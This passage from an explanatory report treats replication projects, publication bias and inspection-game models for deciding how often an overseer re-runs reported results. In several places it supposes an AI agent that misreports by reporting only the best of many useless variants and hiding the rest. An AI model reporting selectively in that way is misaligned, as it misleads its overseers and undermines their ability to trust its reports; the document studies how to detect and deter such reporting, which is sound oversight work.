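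Estimates from human science vary for much the same reason. A failed replication is informative only if a true effect would probably have replicated. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, consider an experimental economics result with p = 0.05 and a replication of the same size. The chance that the true effect is close to zero is 16% before the replication, 21% after a failure and 2% after a success. They expect the result to replicate only a quarter of the time, even though most such effects are not close to zero. Holzmeister and colleagues cite a much larger change for psychology, where a failure cut the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 6%. That is what one would expect if replications detected true effects about 95% of the time.

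Checking several reports from the same sender can separate selection from bad luck. Suppose the overseer re-runs ten reports with four seeds each. If an honest sender's variants all have true gains of 1, about five of the reports should be contradicted, and the chance of nine or more contradictions is below 1%. For a sender who always reports the best of 20 useless variants, that chance is 98%. The overseer should compare the count with what an honest sender doing similar work would get, since even honest reports are often contradicted when the effects are small.

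Changed conditions are harder to rule out because they can affect every re-run at once. A new version of a software library might cancel the benefit of all ten variants, and ten failures would then be little better evidence than one. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (Buzbas and Devezer, 2026) shows that if all replications share one set of conditions, their success rate estimates μ, the average over all valid conditions, with a variance of at least μ(1 − μ)ρ, where ρ measures how much conditions matter. With μ at 50% and ρ at 0.1, the standard deviation stays above about 16 percentage points however many replications one runs. If conditions differ each time and each replication yields only a pass or a fail, the results contain no information about ρ.

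Overseers of AI systems have an advantage because they can re-run the agent's own code on the same data and hardware with a fresh seed. This changes almost nothing except chance, so it is close to what Buzbas and Devezer call an exact replication. When the overseer has to use a different set-up, it makes sense to also test a few improvements that are known to work. If those fail too, the set-up is probably at fault.

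### Fixing the criterion in advance

In the example of +2.5 and +0.9, a checker could defend the agent by citing four of the criteria or discredit it by citing the other four. Choosing among them after seeing the result is selective reporting by the checker. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) cites a review that catalogued 50 metrics. It also cites Nosek and Errington's argument that replicators should specify their criteria in advance and let either outcome change their confidence in the original finding.

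The design has to match the criterion, because a sample that gives 90% power for significance may give much less for the sceptical p-value. The overseer should therefore write down the number of seeds, the test, the threshold and what will happen after an inconclusive result. Adding seeds whenever the first batch falls short gives a useless variant another chance to pass. According to Simonsohn, one such second look raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 7%. An overseer who plans the second look can correct for this increase with a stricter threshold.

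## What large replication projects found about selected results

Published findings are selected, because authors choose which results to write up and journals choose which papers to print. Over the past 15 years, large teams have tried to replicate hundreds of these findings with methods fixed in advance. Many failed to replicate, but the share that succeeded is a poor measure of how many results went unreported.

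### Five projects

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. When an article contained several experiments, they normally repeated the last one. On average, the replications had 92% power to detect the reported effect. If all the original estimates had been accurate, about 89 of the 97 positive findings should have replicated, but only 35 did.

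In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues examined all 18 laboratory experiments that compared separate groups of participants and appeared in two top economics journals between 2011 and 2014. They repeated the most important significant finding from each paper, with at least 90% power. Four replications found effects close to zero, whereas chance would explain only one or two such failures.

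Much of the same team then repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals. They collected the data in two stages. The first stage had 90% power to detect an effect three quarters the size of the one reported. If the result was not significant, they added participants until the combined sample had 90% power to detect an effect half the reported size. Even so, the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that eight of the 21 findings failed to replicate.

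Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 laboratory experiments from 23 high-impact papers. Unlike the other projects, this one deliberately included a fair number of null (not statistically significant) results, which made up 22 of its 158 effects. Counting an effect as replicated if it met most of five criteria, 80% of the null effects replicated, compared with 40% of the positive ones.

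SCORE is the largest of the five. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports SCORE's tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The researchers collected new data for 98 of the papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used. Independent reviewers, including an original author where one was willing, assessed each plan before the work began.

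The table gives effect sizes as correlations (r), which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Project | Positive findings that replicated | Effect size, original and replication |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 35 of 97 (36%) | Mean r 0.40 and 0.20 |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 11 of 18 (61%) | Mean r 0.47 and 0.28 |
| Experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 13 of 21 (62%) | About 50% smaller |
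| Cancer biology, 2021 | 40%, by most of five criteria | Median 85% smaller |
| SCORE, 2026 | 49.3% of papers | Median r 0.25 and 0.10 |

Except in cancer biology, a finding counts as replicated if the new result was significant in the same direction. SCORE's replication rate of 49.3% gives each paper equal weight. Counting each claim separately gives 55.1%, because papers with several tested claims did somewhat better. Replications were null for 40.4% of papers, and 9.7% had significant results that went against the original. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance.

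SCORE measured replication success with 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. It was lowest when the original estimate had to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, and highest when the original and replication results were pooled. The rate fell in the middle when success meant a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and the replicators' own judgments of success matched this criterion almost exactly.

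### From a random sample to a finished replication

SCORE began with a random sample of 3,900 papers, but it completed replications for only 164. The numbers fell in steps:

- 1,500 papers became eligible for replication.
- Research teams started work on 198 of these.
- They finished 164.

The project limited the number of eligible papers to 1,500. Most of the eligible papers that were not replicated lacked a team with the right expertise, equipment and budget, and this changed the mix of fields. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the finished replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%.

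Papers that dropped out after a replication had started are the greater concern, because a team might abandon a replication that is going badly. But there were only 34 of these, and SCORE's success rate would have been 41% if all of them had failed and 58% if all had succeeded. The earlier drop from 1,500 papers to 198 happened before anyone had a result, so it could bias the rate only if studies that are easy to repeat are more or less reliable than others. Comparing SCORE's two phases gives a rough check on this. Teams completed 139 replications from the 600 papers in the first phase but only 25 from the 900 in the second, and the success rates were almost the same, at 49.5% and 48.0%. With only 25 papers in the second phase, however, a difference of 15 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

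The psychology project had similar losses. The three journals it sampled published 488 articles in 2008. Of these, 158 became available to replicators, and teams claimed 111. They finished 100 replications by the deadline. The unclaimed studies often needed macaques, brain scanners or participants with autism, so the project's results mainly cover studies that are easier to repeat.

Of the large replication projects, the one in cancer biology lost the most experiments after planning began. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 from 23. The data needed to choose a sample size were public for four of the 193. Replication plans for 29 papers were reviewed and published, and *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility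 Project* covers the 11 papers whose replications the teams stopped or only partly finished. The papers the project dropped were often the ones nobody could work out how to repeat, so if vague papers are also less reliable, the project's success rate is too high.

### Why the replication rate does not reveal suppressed null results

Vu proved that the usual replication rate does not depend on how many null results authors and journals suppress. Yet in a survey he cites, over 90% of researchers named selective reporting as a contributor to irreproducible science.

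The replication rate is the share of significant findings that replicate, so null results are not part of the calculation. Suppose researchers study 100 questions, and there is a real effect in 30 of them. Each researcher runs one analysis, with 70% power. They find 21 of the real effects and about two false positives. If replicators then use samples large enough to detect any real effect, about 92% of the 23 findings will replicate. The rate would be the same whether the other 77 results were all published or all unpublished.

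Suppression distorts the literature even when it doesn't change the replication rate. In Vu's drug example, it raises the average published estimate from 2.50 to 2.99, but the replication rate stays at 77%.

The same argument applies to any measure that uses only significant original results, including the shrinkage in effect size. SCORE replicated only positive claims, and that choice is itself a form of selection, so the median effect could have fallen from 0.25 to 0.10 even if every null result had been published.

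Unlike suppression, searching among analyses adds false findings. Suppose each researcher tries 20 independent analyses of the same question and reports a significant one if there is one. Almost all of the 30 real effects reach significance, but so do about 28 of the 70 nonexistent ones, and only 53% of the findings replicate. Vu's proof takes the pool of studies and their results as given, so it doesn't cover the effect of suppression on how researchers analyze their data. If the difficulty of publishing null results encourages them to search this way, suppression lowers the replication rate indirectly.

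This limits what an overseer can learn from counting successful re-runs. If an AI agent's variants are all useless, a significant gain will replicate only 2.5% of the time, whether the agent reports all its variants or hides most of them. The overseer could infer from a low success rate that the agent's significant results shouldn't be trusted, but not how many other results the agent had left out.

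### Predicting the rates from the original studies

If suppression doesn't lower the replication rate, noisy original studies and the usual way of choosing a replication's sample size might, and Vu tested whether these two were enough to explain it. Using only the original results, he estimated the spread of true effects and standard errors in each field, including unpublished studies. He then simulated a million studies, kept those likely to be published and chosen for replication, and repeated them with the real replicators' sample-size rule. His model left out searching among analyses, changes in population and botched replications.

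| Field | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Predicted relative effect | Observed relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | 60% | 61% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, first stage | 55% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Psychology | 55% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Vu added the average relative effects across studies to the main results in the 2023 version of the paper. The psychology figures cover the 73 of 100 studies whose statistics suited the model.

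In economics and the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the predictions are close enough that no further explanation seems necessary. In psychology, the replicators aimed for 92% and got 35%, and the model accounts for about two thirds of that gap. The psychology effects also shrank much more than predicted, so something else must have gone wrong.

The close match in economics is only weak evidence for the prediction because the sample is small. Eleven of 18 replications succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 83% for the underlying rate, so quite different predictions would also have fit the data. Vu also warns that a good fit does not rule out other causes.

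### Estimating how much selection there was

Comparing how often originals and replications are significant is a simple way to detect selection in these projects. If nobody selects results and a replication has the same sample size as the original, each has the same chance of being significant. In the psychology project, 97% of the originals were positive, but only 36% of the replications were significant, even though the replications had slightly larger samples on average. Such a large difference must come from selection, unless conditions changed a great deal or the replicators made serious mistakes.

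Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, use this comparison to estimate the strength of selection. Without selection, there should be as many pairs in which only the original is significant as pairs in which only the replication is. If a project finds 60 pairs of the first kind and 6 of the second, about 54 pairs with a null original are missing, which means a null result was only a tenth as likely as a significant one to enter the project. Real replications usually differ from the originals in sample size, so they adjust for this and model the true effects and the probability of publication together.

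By one estimate, significant results in experimental economics were over 30 times as likely to be published as null ones. In psychology, the estimated ratio was over 100 when significant results were compared with those that missed even the looser 10% threshold, and nearly 5 when they were compared with results between the 5% and 10% thresholds. A second method, based only on how the original studies' estimates vary with their standard errors, gives a ratio of about 26 for economics and 59 for the larger psychology figure. The agreement is reassuring, but none of these estimates is precise. The economics estimate of 30, for example, is also compatible with a ratio of about 12.

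The word "published" is also slightly misleading here, because the economics project deliberately picked a significant finding from each paper. The estimate therefore reflects the replicators' choices as well as those of authors and editors. A paper may also have contained several null results that nobody tried to replicate. Still, Andrews and Kasy went through the journals and found that the project had excluded no paper for lack of a significant result, since every experiment of this type that the two journals published in four years had produced at least one.

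Correcting for the estimated selection makes a large difference to how one should read the original papers. In economics, it raised the number of original confidence intervals that included zero from 2 of 18 to 12 of 18.

Andrews and Kasy also found no clear sign that selection was worse in psychology than in economics. Psychology's lower replication rate seems to come from smaller true effects, which were on average about half as large, relative to the noise, as those in economics. Both comparisons are imprecise. A lower replication rate therefore does not necessarily mean that researchers in a field hide more results.

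Their comparison of pairs needs some null originals, so it can't be made with SCORE's replications. But SCORE also examined all the claims in 200 papers and found that 89.6% of 3,066 were significant. A field that reported all its results could reach that percentage by testing mostly true hypotheses with high power, but then far more than half of its findings should replicate. The percentage of significant claims and the replication rate together are therefore better evidence of selection than the replication rate alone. A future project could learn more by replicating a random sample of all published results, including null ones. Vu's simulations suggest that the prediction interval would then be a good measure of selection, because about 95% of replications would fall inside it if journals published everything, and fewer would if they suppressed null results.

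### Low power, choice of analysis, changed populations and poor replications

Low power in the original studies probably explains much of the decline in effect sizes. The median original sample in SCORE was 206. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has about 30% power, and a correlation below about 0.14 would not be significant. Even without any manipulation, the significant estimates would average 0.18, which is about halfway between 0.10 and the median of 0.25 reported in SCORE's original studies. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians as describing one typical study.

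Because reported effects were inflated, the replications also had less power than they seemed to. Their median power to detect the reported effect was 99.6%, but a sample of 545, the median for SCORE's replications, would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of SCORE's failed replications therefore likely missed real but small effects. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the true effects among its 21 findings averaged 71% of their reported size. The average across all 21 was about 50%, so inflation is not the whole explanation, and some of the other findings were probably false positives.

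The evidence on choice of analysis is less direct. Vu added a crude form of manipulation to the model, in which some researchers report results just short of significance as significant. When these made up about 10% of all significant claims, a share taken from earlier research, the replication rate fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But the model does not include researchers who try 20 analyses, which distorts results more than reporting a near miss as significant. Laboratory experiments also leave researchers fewer choices of analysis than surveys or administrative records do, so the small role of manipulation in economics experiments may not hold for other research.

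SCORE weakly suggests that noise matters more than choice of analysis. The median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11 where replicators collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 where they used existing data. Researchers working with existing data usually have more room to choose an analysis, so one would expect their effects to shrink more if such choices were the main problem. However, the two groups of studies differ in many other ways, including discipline.

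A true finding could fail to replicate because the population has changed. SCORE's researchers give the example of a 2009 American study that showed participants material about President Obama. A later replicator has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. Such changes may partly explain why 9.7% of papers had replications that were significant in the opposite direction. If the true effect is zero or has the reported sign, chance produces a significant reversal at most 2.5% of the time. But an original study with low power can also get the sign wrong, and SCORE's data don't separate the two explanations.

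*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of population more directly by repeating 28 psychology findings with participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings replicated. Nearly all the effects that were close to zero overall showed no significant variation between samples. If differences between populations explained the failures, those effects should have appeared in some places and not in others. The results are therefore good evidence that changed populations are not the main reason psychology findings fail to replicate, at least for short experiments that are easy to run anywhere.

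To see whether poor replications explained the failures, the Open Science Collaboration checked whether better teams succeeded more often. Replication success had a correlation of −0.10 with a team's experience and expertise, and −0.07 with the team's rating of its own work. Neither differs reliably from zero. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better, with a correlation of −0.33 between the original p-value and success. However, self-ratings are weak evidence of quality, and replications that independent raters considered more challenging failed somewhat more often.

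The p-values of the failed psychology replications were spread widely, almost as they would be if there were no effects to find, though the small departure from that pattern suggested at least one missed effect. If most of these replications had narrowly missed a real effect, their p-values would have clustered just above 0.05, so bad luck cannot explain most of the failures. Badly run experiments that destroyed real effects would produce the same spread, so this test can't rule out incompetence by the replicators. Having the original authors review the plans is a better safeguard, and four of the five projects asked for this in some form before collecting data.

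### A retracted claim of high replicability

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that better research practices could solve most of these problems. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated each other's experiments. The laboratories used large samples, shared their materials and registered their plans in advance. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, and the effects were on average 97% as large as in the original tests.

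*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors had concluded that the analyses behind the main claim were not preregistered, although the paper said they were, and that the research team had chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing data. Critics had pointed out that the project originally set out to study a different question, whether effects shrink as an experiment is repeated. The team accepted that the preregistration statement was wrong but disputed the other criticisms.

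The researchers had registered plans for the individual experiments but not for the analysis that combined them, which left them free to choose the headline result. The retraction did not show that the individual experiments were faulty, and large original samples should raise the replication rate anyway. But the project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so even a correctly reported 86% could not have shown which of the practices helped.

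## How often to re-run so that selective reporting does not pay

A receiver can't tell from a replication project's success rate how many results senders left out, but one who worries about future reports may not need to know. If re-runs are frequent enough, and a contradiction harms the sender enough, the sender no longer gains by leaving results out. A short calculation gives the required frequency.

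### The deterrence condition

Suppose selective reporting earns the sender g more than honest reporting, perhaps because a larger reported gain brings a larger bonus. The receiver re-runs each reported result with probability r. If the re-run contradicts the report, the sender loses L. Honest senders can lose L too, because the receiver sees the contradiction but not its cause.

A selective sender meets a contradiction with probability r·d, where d is the detection probability, so selection pays g − r·d·L on average. An honest sender meets one with probability r·a, where a is the false alarm probability, so honesty pays −r·a·L. Honesty is at least as good when

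−r·a·L ≥ g − r·d·L

Collecting the terms that contain r gives r(d − a)L ≥ g, or

r ≥ g / ((d − a)L)

For the agent with 20 useless variants and an overseer who checks with four fresh seeds, d is 0.975. Suppose L is five times g. If an honest sender's variants truly gain 1.87 points, a is about 0.04 and r must be at least 0.21. If they truly gain 1 point, a is about 0.48 and r must be at least 0.41. The overseer has to check about twice as many reports in the second case only because honest senders fail almost half of their checks. The profit from selection and the chance of detecting it are the same in both cases.

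Since r cannot exceed 1, the penalty must be at least g/(d − a). With a smaller penalty, selective reporting benefits the sender even if the receiver re-runs every report. The penalty can easily be too small when each re-run is small, as the next table shows for L = 5g and an honest sender whose variants truly gain 1 point.

| Fresh seeds per re-run | a | Re-run rate needed | Average seeds per report | Honest sender's expected loss |
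|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.39, so impossible | – | – |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.99g |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 0.07g |

Re-runs with four seeds use less computing in total than re-runs with 12, but with four seeds an honest sender loses almost as much per report as they would gain by reporting selectively.

More accurate re-runs reduce an honest sender's expected loss, but a harsher penalty doesn't. At the lowest re-run rate that deters selection, that loss is r·a·L = a·g/(d − a), which does not depend on the penalty L. In 1968, Gary Becker recommended the highest possible penalties for crime and the lowest possible chance of catching offenders, as Franckx recounts in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002). Doing the same with re-runs would save the receiver money, but honest senders would lose just as much on average, in rarer and larger amounts.

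### When a contradiction also cancels the gain

So far the selective sender has kept g even after a contradiction, like a researcher who already has the promotion. Often the receiver will instead withdraw the bonus or drop the method. Selection then pays g(1 − r·d) − r·d·L, and the condition becomes

r ≥ g / ((d − a)L + d·g)

With L = 5g, the required rates fall from 0.21 to 0.18 and from 0.41 to 0.29.

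If the receiver only cancels the gain, by discarding results that fail a re-run, the sender has no reason to stop selecting apart from the effort of searching. L is then zero, so the sender keeps the gain from every selected report that escapes contradiction and loses nothing on the others. In the example, 2.5% of selected reports would escape even if the overseer re-ran them all.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) derives a similar condition for an inspector who announces a test in advance and sometimes accuses an honest party. The inspector examines evidence at every stage, and so chooses how strict the test should be rather than how often to apply it. The paper also assumes that a false accusation harms an honest party less than a true one harms a guilty party. The same assumption would lower the required rate here. If further investigation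 cleared enough honest senders to halve the average harm from a false alarm, the rate in the harder example would fall from 0.29 to 0.22.

### Deciding after the report arrives

The deterrence condition treats r as fixed, but a receiver who has not committed to a rate can decide whether to re-run each report after it arrives. Suppose a re-run costs the receiver c, and exposing a selected report saves the receiver V. If every sender were honest, the receiver would gain nothing from re-runs and would stop. Senders would then start to select, which would make re-runs worthwhile again. If c is below d·V and the penalty is large enough to deter selection at some re-run rate, the only stable outcome is for both sides to randomise.

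Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and describe later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

The sender's selection rate and the receiver's re-run rate must each leave the other side indifferent. Let f be the share of reports that senders produce by selection. A re-run then saves f·d·V on average, and the receiver is indifferent when this equals the cost of a re-run, c, so f = c/(d·V). The sender is indifferent when the re-run rate r equals the rate in the deterrence condition. So the selection rate depends on the receiver's costs and benefits, and the re-run rate depends on the sender's.

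Raising the penalty L does not make senders select less often. If V is ten times c, they select about 10% of the time, whatever L is. Doubling L from 5g to 10g roughly halves the re-run rate, from 0.21 to 0.11, so the share of all reports that are selected and escape contradiction rises from 8.1% to 9.2%.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Critics replied that the result depends on how the game is set up. Franckx reports Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection that the police usually announce a policy and keep to it, and that penalties matter if the police move first. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the result misleading for tax evasion because the players' payoffs are not independent.

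It also matters who collects the penalty. If the receiver gained from each penalty, a larger L would make checking more attractive, and the selection rate would have to fall before the receiver was again indifferent between checking and not checking. Franckx assumes that the fines don't go to the enforcer and that people can choose among several degrees of violation. In this model, small changes in the fines don't alter how often people choose each degree, but large changes can alter which degrees they choose between. For example, a much harsher penalty for searching 20 variants might lead senders to search five instead.

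### Committing first

A receiver who announces the re-run rate first and keeps to it can do much better. This arrangement is called inspector leadership. Once r is slightly above the rate in the deterrence condition, honest reporting has a higher expected payoff than selection, so a sender who maximizes expected payoff will always report honestly. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves that the committed inspector needs the same inspection rate as in the game without commitment, and that the only change is that the other side now obeys the rules instead of sometimes breaking them.

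Suppose we ignore the cost of false alarms. Without commitment, the receiver is indifferent between re-running a report and accepting it, and accepting it costs f·V = c/d on average, or about 1.03c. With commitment, there are no selected reports, so the receiver's only cost is that of re-running, which averages r·c per report, or 0.21c in the easier example. Commitment therefore reduces the receiver's cost by about four fifths, even though the receiver re-runs the same share of reports.

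Economists who study contracts often assume this kind of commitment. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, considered people whose income others can observe only by paying to verify it. The parties agree in advance when verification will happen, and Townsend used this to explain why simple debt is so common. A lender who investigates only borrowers who fail to pay rarely has to investigate anyone. The agreement makes lying unprofitable from the start, just as an announced re-run rate does for reports.

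### Keeping the promise once everyone is honest

If the receiver's commitment to re-run deters selection, the receiver spends c on every re-run and finds no selection, and any contradictions are false alarms. The receiver will then be tempted to skip the next re-run, and a sender who expects this will begin to select. Von Stengel observes that an inspector without commitment power would "not inspect in response" to legal behaviour.

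Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the receiver is keeping the promise, because a random audit policy is extremely difficult to monitor (Pollrich, 2017, *Mediated audits*). Suppose an overseer promises a re-run rate of 0.21 and carries out 14 re-runs on 100 reports. The overseer may have cut the rate by a third, but an overseer who kept to 0.21 would also do 14 or fewer about one time in 20.

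A public random draw solves this part of the problem. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides, with a probability anyone can verify, whether the inspector inspects. An overseer could similarly name a public lottery in advance and, after the senders have submitted their reports, use its numbers to choose which ones to re-run. Anyone could then see which re-runs were due, and the overseer could publish every result, including the uneventful ones. Paying for the re-runs in advance would also help, because skipping one would no longer save money.

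Delegation is another solution. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can achieve the results of full commitment by delegating tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. The government does less well if it keeps control of the audits and commits to the same totals itself. A laboratory or journal could likewise give the re-run budget to a separate team and pay it for completing the scheduled checks. Paying the team for contradictions would bring back the original difficulty, because the team would find almost none once senders were honest.

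A fixed number of re-runs can also fail if the sender can count them. In von Stengel's game, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other side follows the rules while any inspections remain, then breaks them in every later period when it has something to gain. Using a separate random draw to decide whether to re-run each report avoids this, because earlier re-runs then don't affect the chance of the next one. If the budget is fixed, the inspector should save some of it for late in the series. With one inspection for ten periods, and a penalty as large as the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector should inspect the last period with probability 2/11 and each of the others with probability 1/11.

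### Two models of fraud in science

Readers of scientific papers usually haven't promised to check them, so the game without commitment describes them better. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models such a game. A scientist chooses between radical and incremental research. If the project fails, the scientist can fake a success or submit nothing. A reader of the published paper can then put effort into checking it and gains recognition for exposing a fake.

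In their model, a check always exposes a fake and never harms an honest author, and exposure cancels the benefit of publication. With d = 1 and a = 0, the second version of the deterrence condition reduces to g/(L + g), which is the rate at which their readers check when they check at all. For L = 5g, that is one paper in six. As in the simpler game, the faking rate depends on the reader's payoffs, and a harsher penalty leads readers to check less. Every equilibrium includes some faking, because readers would not check a literature they fully trusted.

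A scientist's choice between radical and incremental research also affects whether readers check the results. Readers may never check incremental papers, because exposing a fake one brings little recognition. In one numerical example, radical research has just under a 10% chance of ending in a published fake, and readers check more than half of the published papers. When the reward for incremental work rises from 15 to 80, the scientist switches to it, the chance of a published fake rises to 12%, and nobody checks. Detected fraud is therefore a poor guide to where fraud is common, since it also depends on which papers readers check.

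For the same reason, making checks easier can increase undetected fraud. This never happens if scientists keep doing the same type of research, but easier checks may lead them to switch to a type that readers ignore. In another example, the chance of an undetected fake rises from 24% to 27% after checking becomes easier. Greater pressure to publish can reduce undetected fraud, because readers expect more temptation and have more to gain from exposing a rival. Whether these effects occur depends on the chosen payoffs, and Lacetera and Zirulia did not estimate how often they occur in practice.

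Their most useful result for a receiver concerns how many papers a journal editor should check. *Nature Immunology* had begun to pick one accepted article at random for extra checks before each issue, and the *Journal of Cell Biology* checked every accepted manuscript, mainly for manipulated images. In the model, an editor who commits to checking at least g/(L + g) of papers eliminates fraud completely. An editor who checks fewer can make matters worse, because readers who know the editor may already have checked a paper are less willing to check it themselves. Lacetera and Zirulia sum this up as "check a lot or do not check at all". The advice seems too strong for a receiver whose reports nobody else would check, since there would be no other checking to discourage.

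The model has only one reader, but an important paper has many. Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, argues that because readers react to each other, it is misleading to assume that each one checks and finds a fraud with a fixed probability p. Under that assumption, the chance that at least one of n readers exposes the fraud is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. But a check takes one reader's time and benefits all of them, so each reader would prefer to leave it to someone else.

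Suppose L is again five times g and each check has a 50% chance of finding a fake. When authors and readers both randomise, each reader would check about 17% of the time if there were two readers, and about 4% of the time if there were ten. The chance of exposure is one in six in both cases. Authors fake slightly more often when there are more readers, because each reader gains less from a check that somebody else might carry out. An author may also exaggerate a result into a landmark finding to attract a larger audience, since a larger audience can make exposure less likely.

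Verbeck concedes that payoffs probably change with the size of the audience. Exposing a famous paper brings more recognition than exposing an obscure one, which could offset the free-riding. Still, a receiver should not assume that someone has checked a result just because thousands have read it.

### How many re-runs it takes to find a bad report

A similar formula answers a question that people easily confuse with deterrence. Suppose a receiver has a large batch of reports, and senders produced a share f of them by selection. A re-run of a randomly chosen report exposes selection with probability f·d, because the report has to be a selected one and the re-run has to contradict it. The chance that n re-runs all fail to do this is (1 − f·d)ⁿ. The chance of exposing at least one selected report is therefore

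1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ

With d = 0.975, it takes 30 re-runs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one selected report if a tenth of the reports are selected, and 306 if one in a hundred is. A tenth may be plausible. Lacetera and Zirulia cite a survey in which up to 10–15% of scientists admitted to conduct such as omitting data that did not fit their theories, although this is a share of scientists, not of reports.

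A re-run can contradict an honest report as well as a selected one. Even if every sender were honest and a were only 0.04, 30 re-runs would produce at least one contradiction about 70% of the time.

The formula depends on the number of re-runs, but deterrence depends on r, the share of reports that the receiver re-runs. Thirty re-runs have the same 95% chance of exposing a selected report in a batch of 100 as in a batch of 10,000. In the batch of 100, r is 0.3, which is enough to deter selective reporting in the easier example. In the batch of 10,000, r is 0.003, so deterrence would require a penalty of more than 350 times the gain.

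A re-run rate can also be high enough to deter selective reporting but unlikely to expose it. A receiver who gets four reports a year and re-runs one at random has a re-run rate of 0.25, which is enough to deter selection in the easier example. If a tenth of reports were selective, that single re-run would have only about a 10% chance of exposing one. If the policy works, f, the fraction of selective reports, is zero, and the sampling formula gives a zero chance of finding any. The formula is for a batch that already exists, when the senders can no longer react.

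### Where the calculation can go wrong

The receiver rarely knows the sender's gain g, so it is safer to set the rate for the largest plausible gain than for the average. A rate based on the average will not deter senders who stand to gain more. At L = 5g, a sender who stands to gain twice as much as expected needs a rate of 0.43 rather than 0.21. The gain also depends on how long the sender searches. If the reward is proportional to the reported improvement, a sender who reports the best of 100 useless variants gains about a third more than one who reports the best of 20, and the required rate rises from 0.21 to 0.29.

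If the receiver can't re-run reports that often, they may be able to reduce g instead. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study how to divide a good among n people when only k of them can be audited. The best policy combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal allocation. A funder who can re-run few reports could similarly make the reward rise less steeply with the reported gain, so that exaggeration earns less.

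The value of d may also be too high, since it fell to about 0.36 in the earlier example where the variants truly differed. At that value, the required rate would be 0.56 even if honest senders never faced a false alarm. The condition also assumes that honest work does better in re-runs than selected work. An honest sender whose variants are all useless, but who still has to claim an improvement, will fail as often as a selective one, so d − a is zero and no rate of checking helps. Such a sender needs to be able to report that nothing worked without being penalized.

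Senders may not respond to the expected penalty for selective reporting. A researcher who tries several analyses and sincerely believes that the best-looking one is correct doesn't see reporting it as a risk. The same goes for an AI system that selects out of habit, and it isn't obvious what would count as a loss to such a system. The threat of a re-run might still make a careless sender more careful. In Verbeck's second model, authors publish errors by accident and can prevent them by taking care, which requires effort. If that effort is small compared with the author's dislike of having published a mistake, even an unnoticed one, every author takes care and readers never need to check.

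Penalties on honest senders are the most serious problem when a is high. A sender who expects to lose 0.99g per report may stop reporting, or report only results so safe that they are of little use. In the first deterrence condition, raising a by 0.1 weakens deterrence as much as lowering d by 0.1. Legal scholars have traditionally made the same claim about convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* argues that the claim is generally wrong, partly because a person's chance of facing a court depends on what they did. The claim holds when a receiver picks reports at random, because honest and selective senders then have the same chance of a re-run. It fails if suspicious reports are re-run more often, because false alarms then matter less.

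Random audits with severe penalties depend on accuracy. Duncan and Nolan find that when audits can lead to wrongful penalties, standard debt contracts are often optimal. These contracts specify exactly when the lender will investigate, so audits are not random.

Rewards are a gentler solution. Mookherjee and Png, who extended Townsend's approach to random audits, found that it is very generally best to reward people whose reports turn out to be truthful when audited. In the deterrence condition, a bonus B for passing a re-run works exactly like a larger penalty, because an honest sender collects it more often than a selective one:

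r ≥ g / ((d − a)(L + B))

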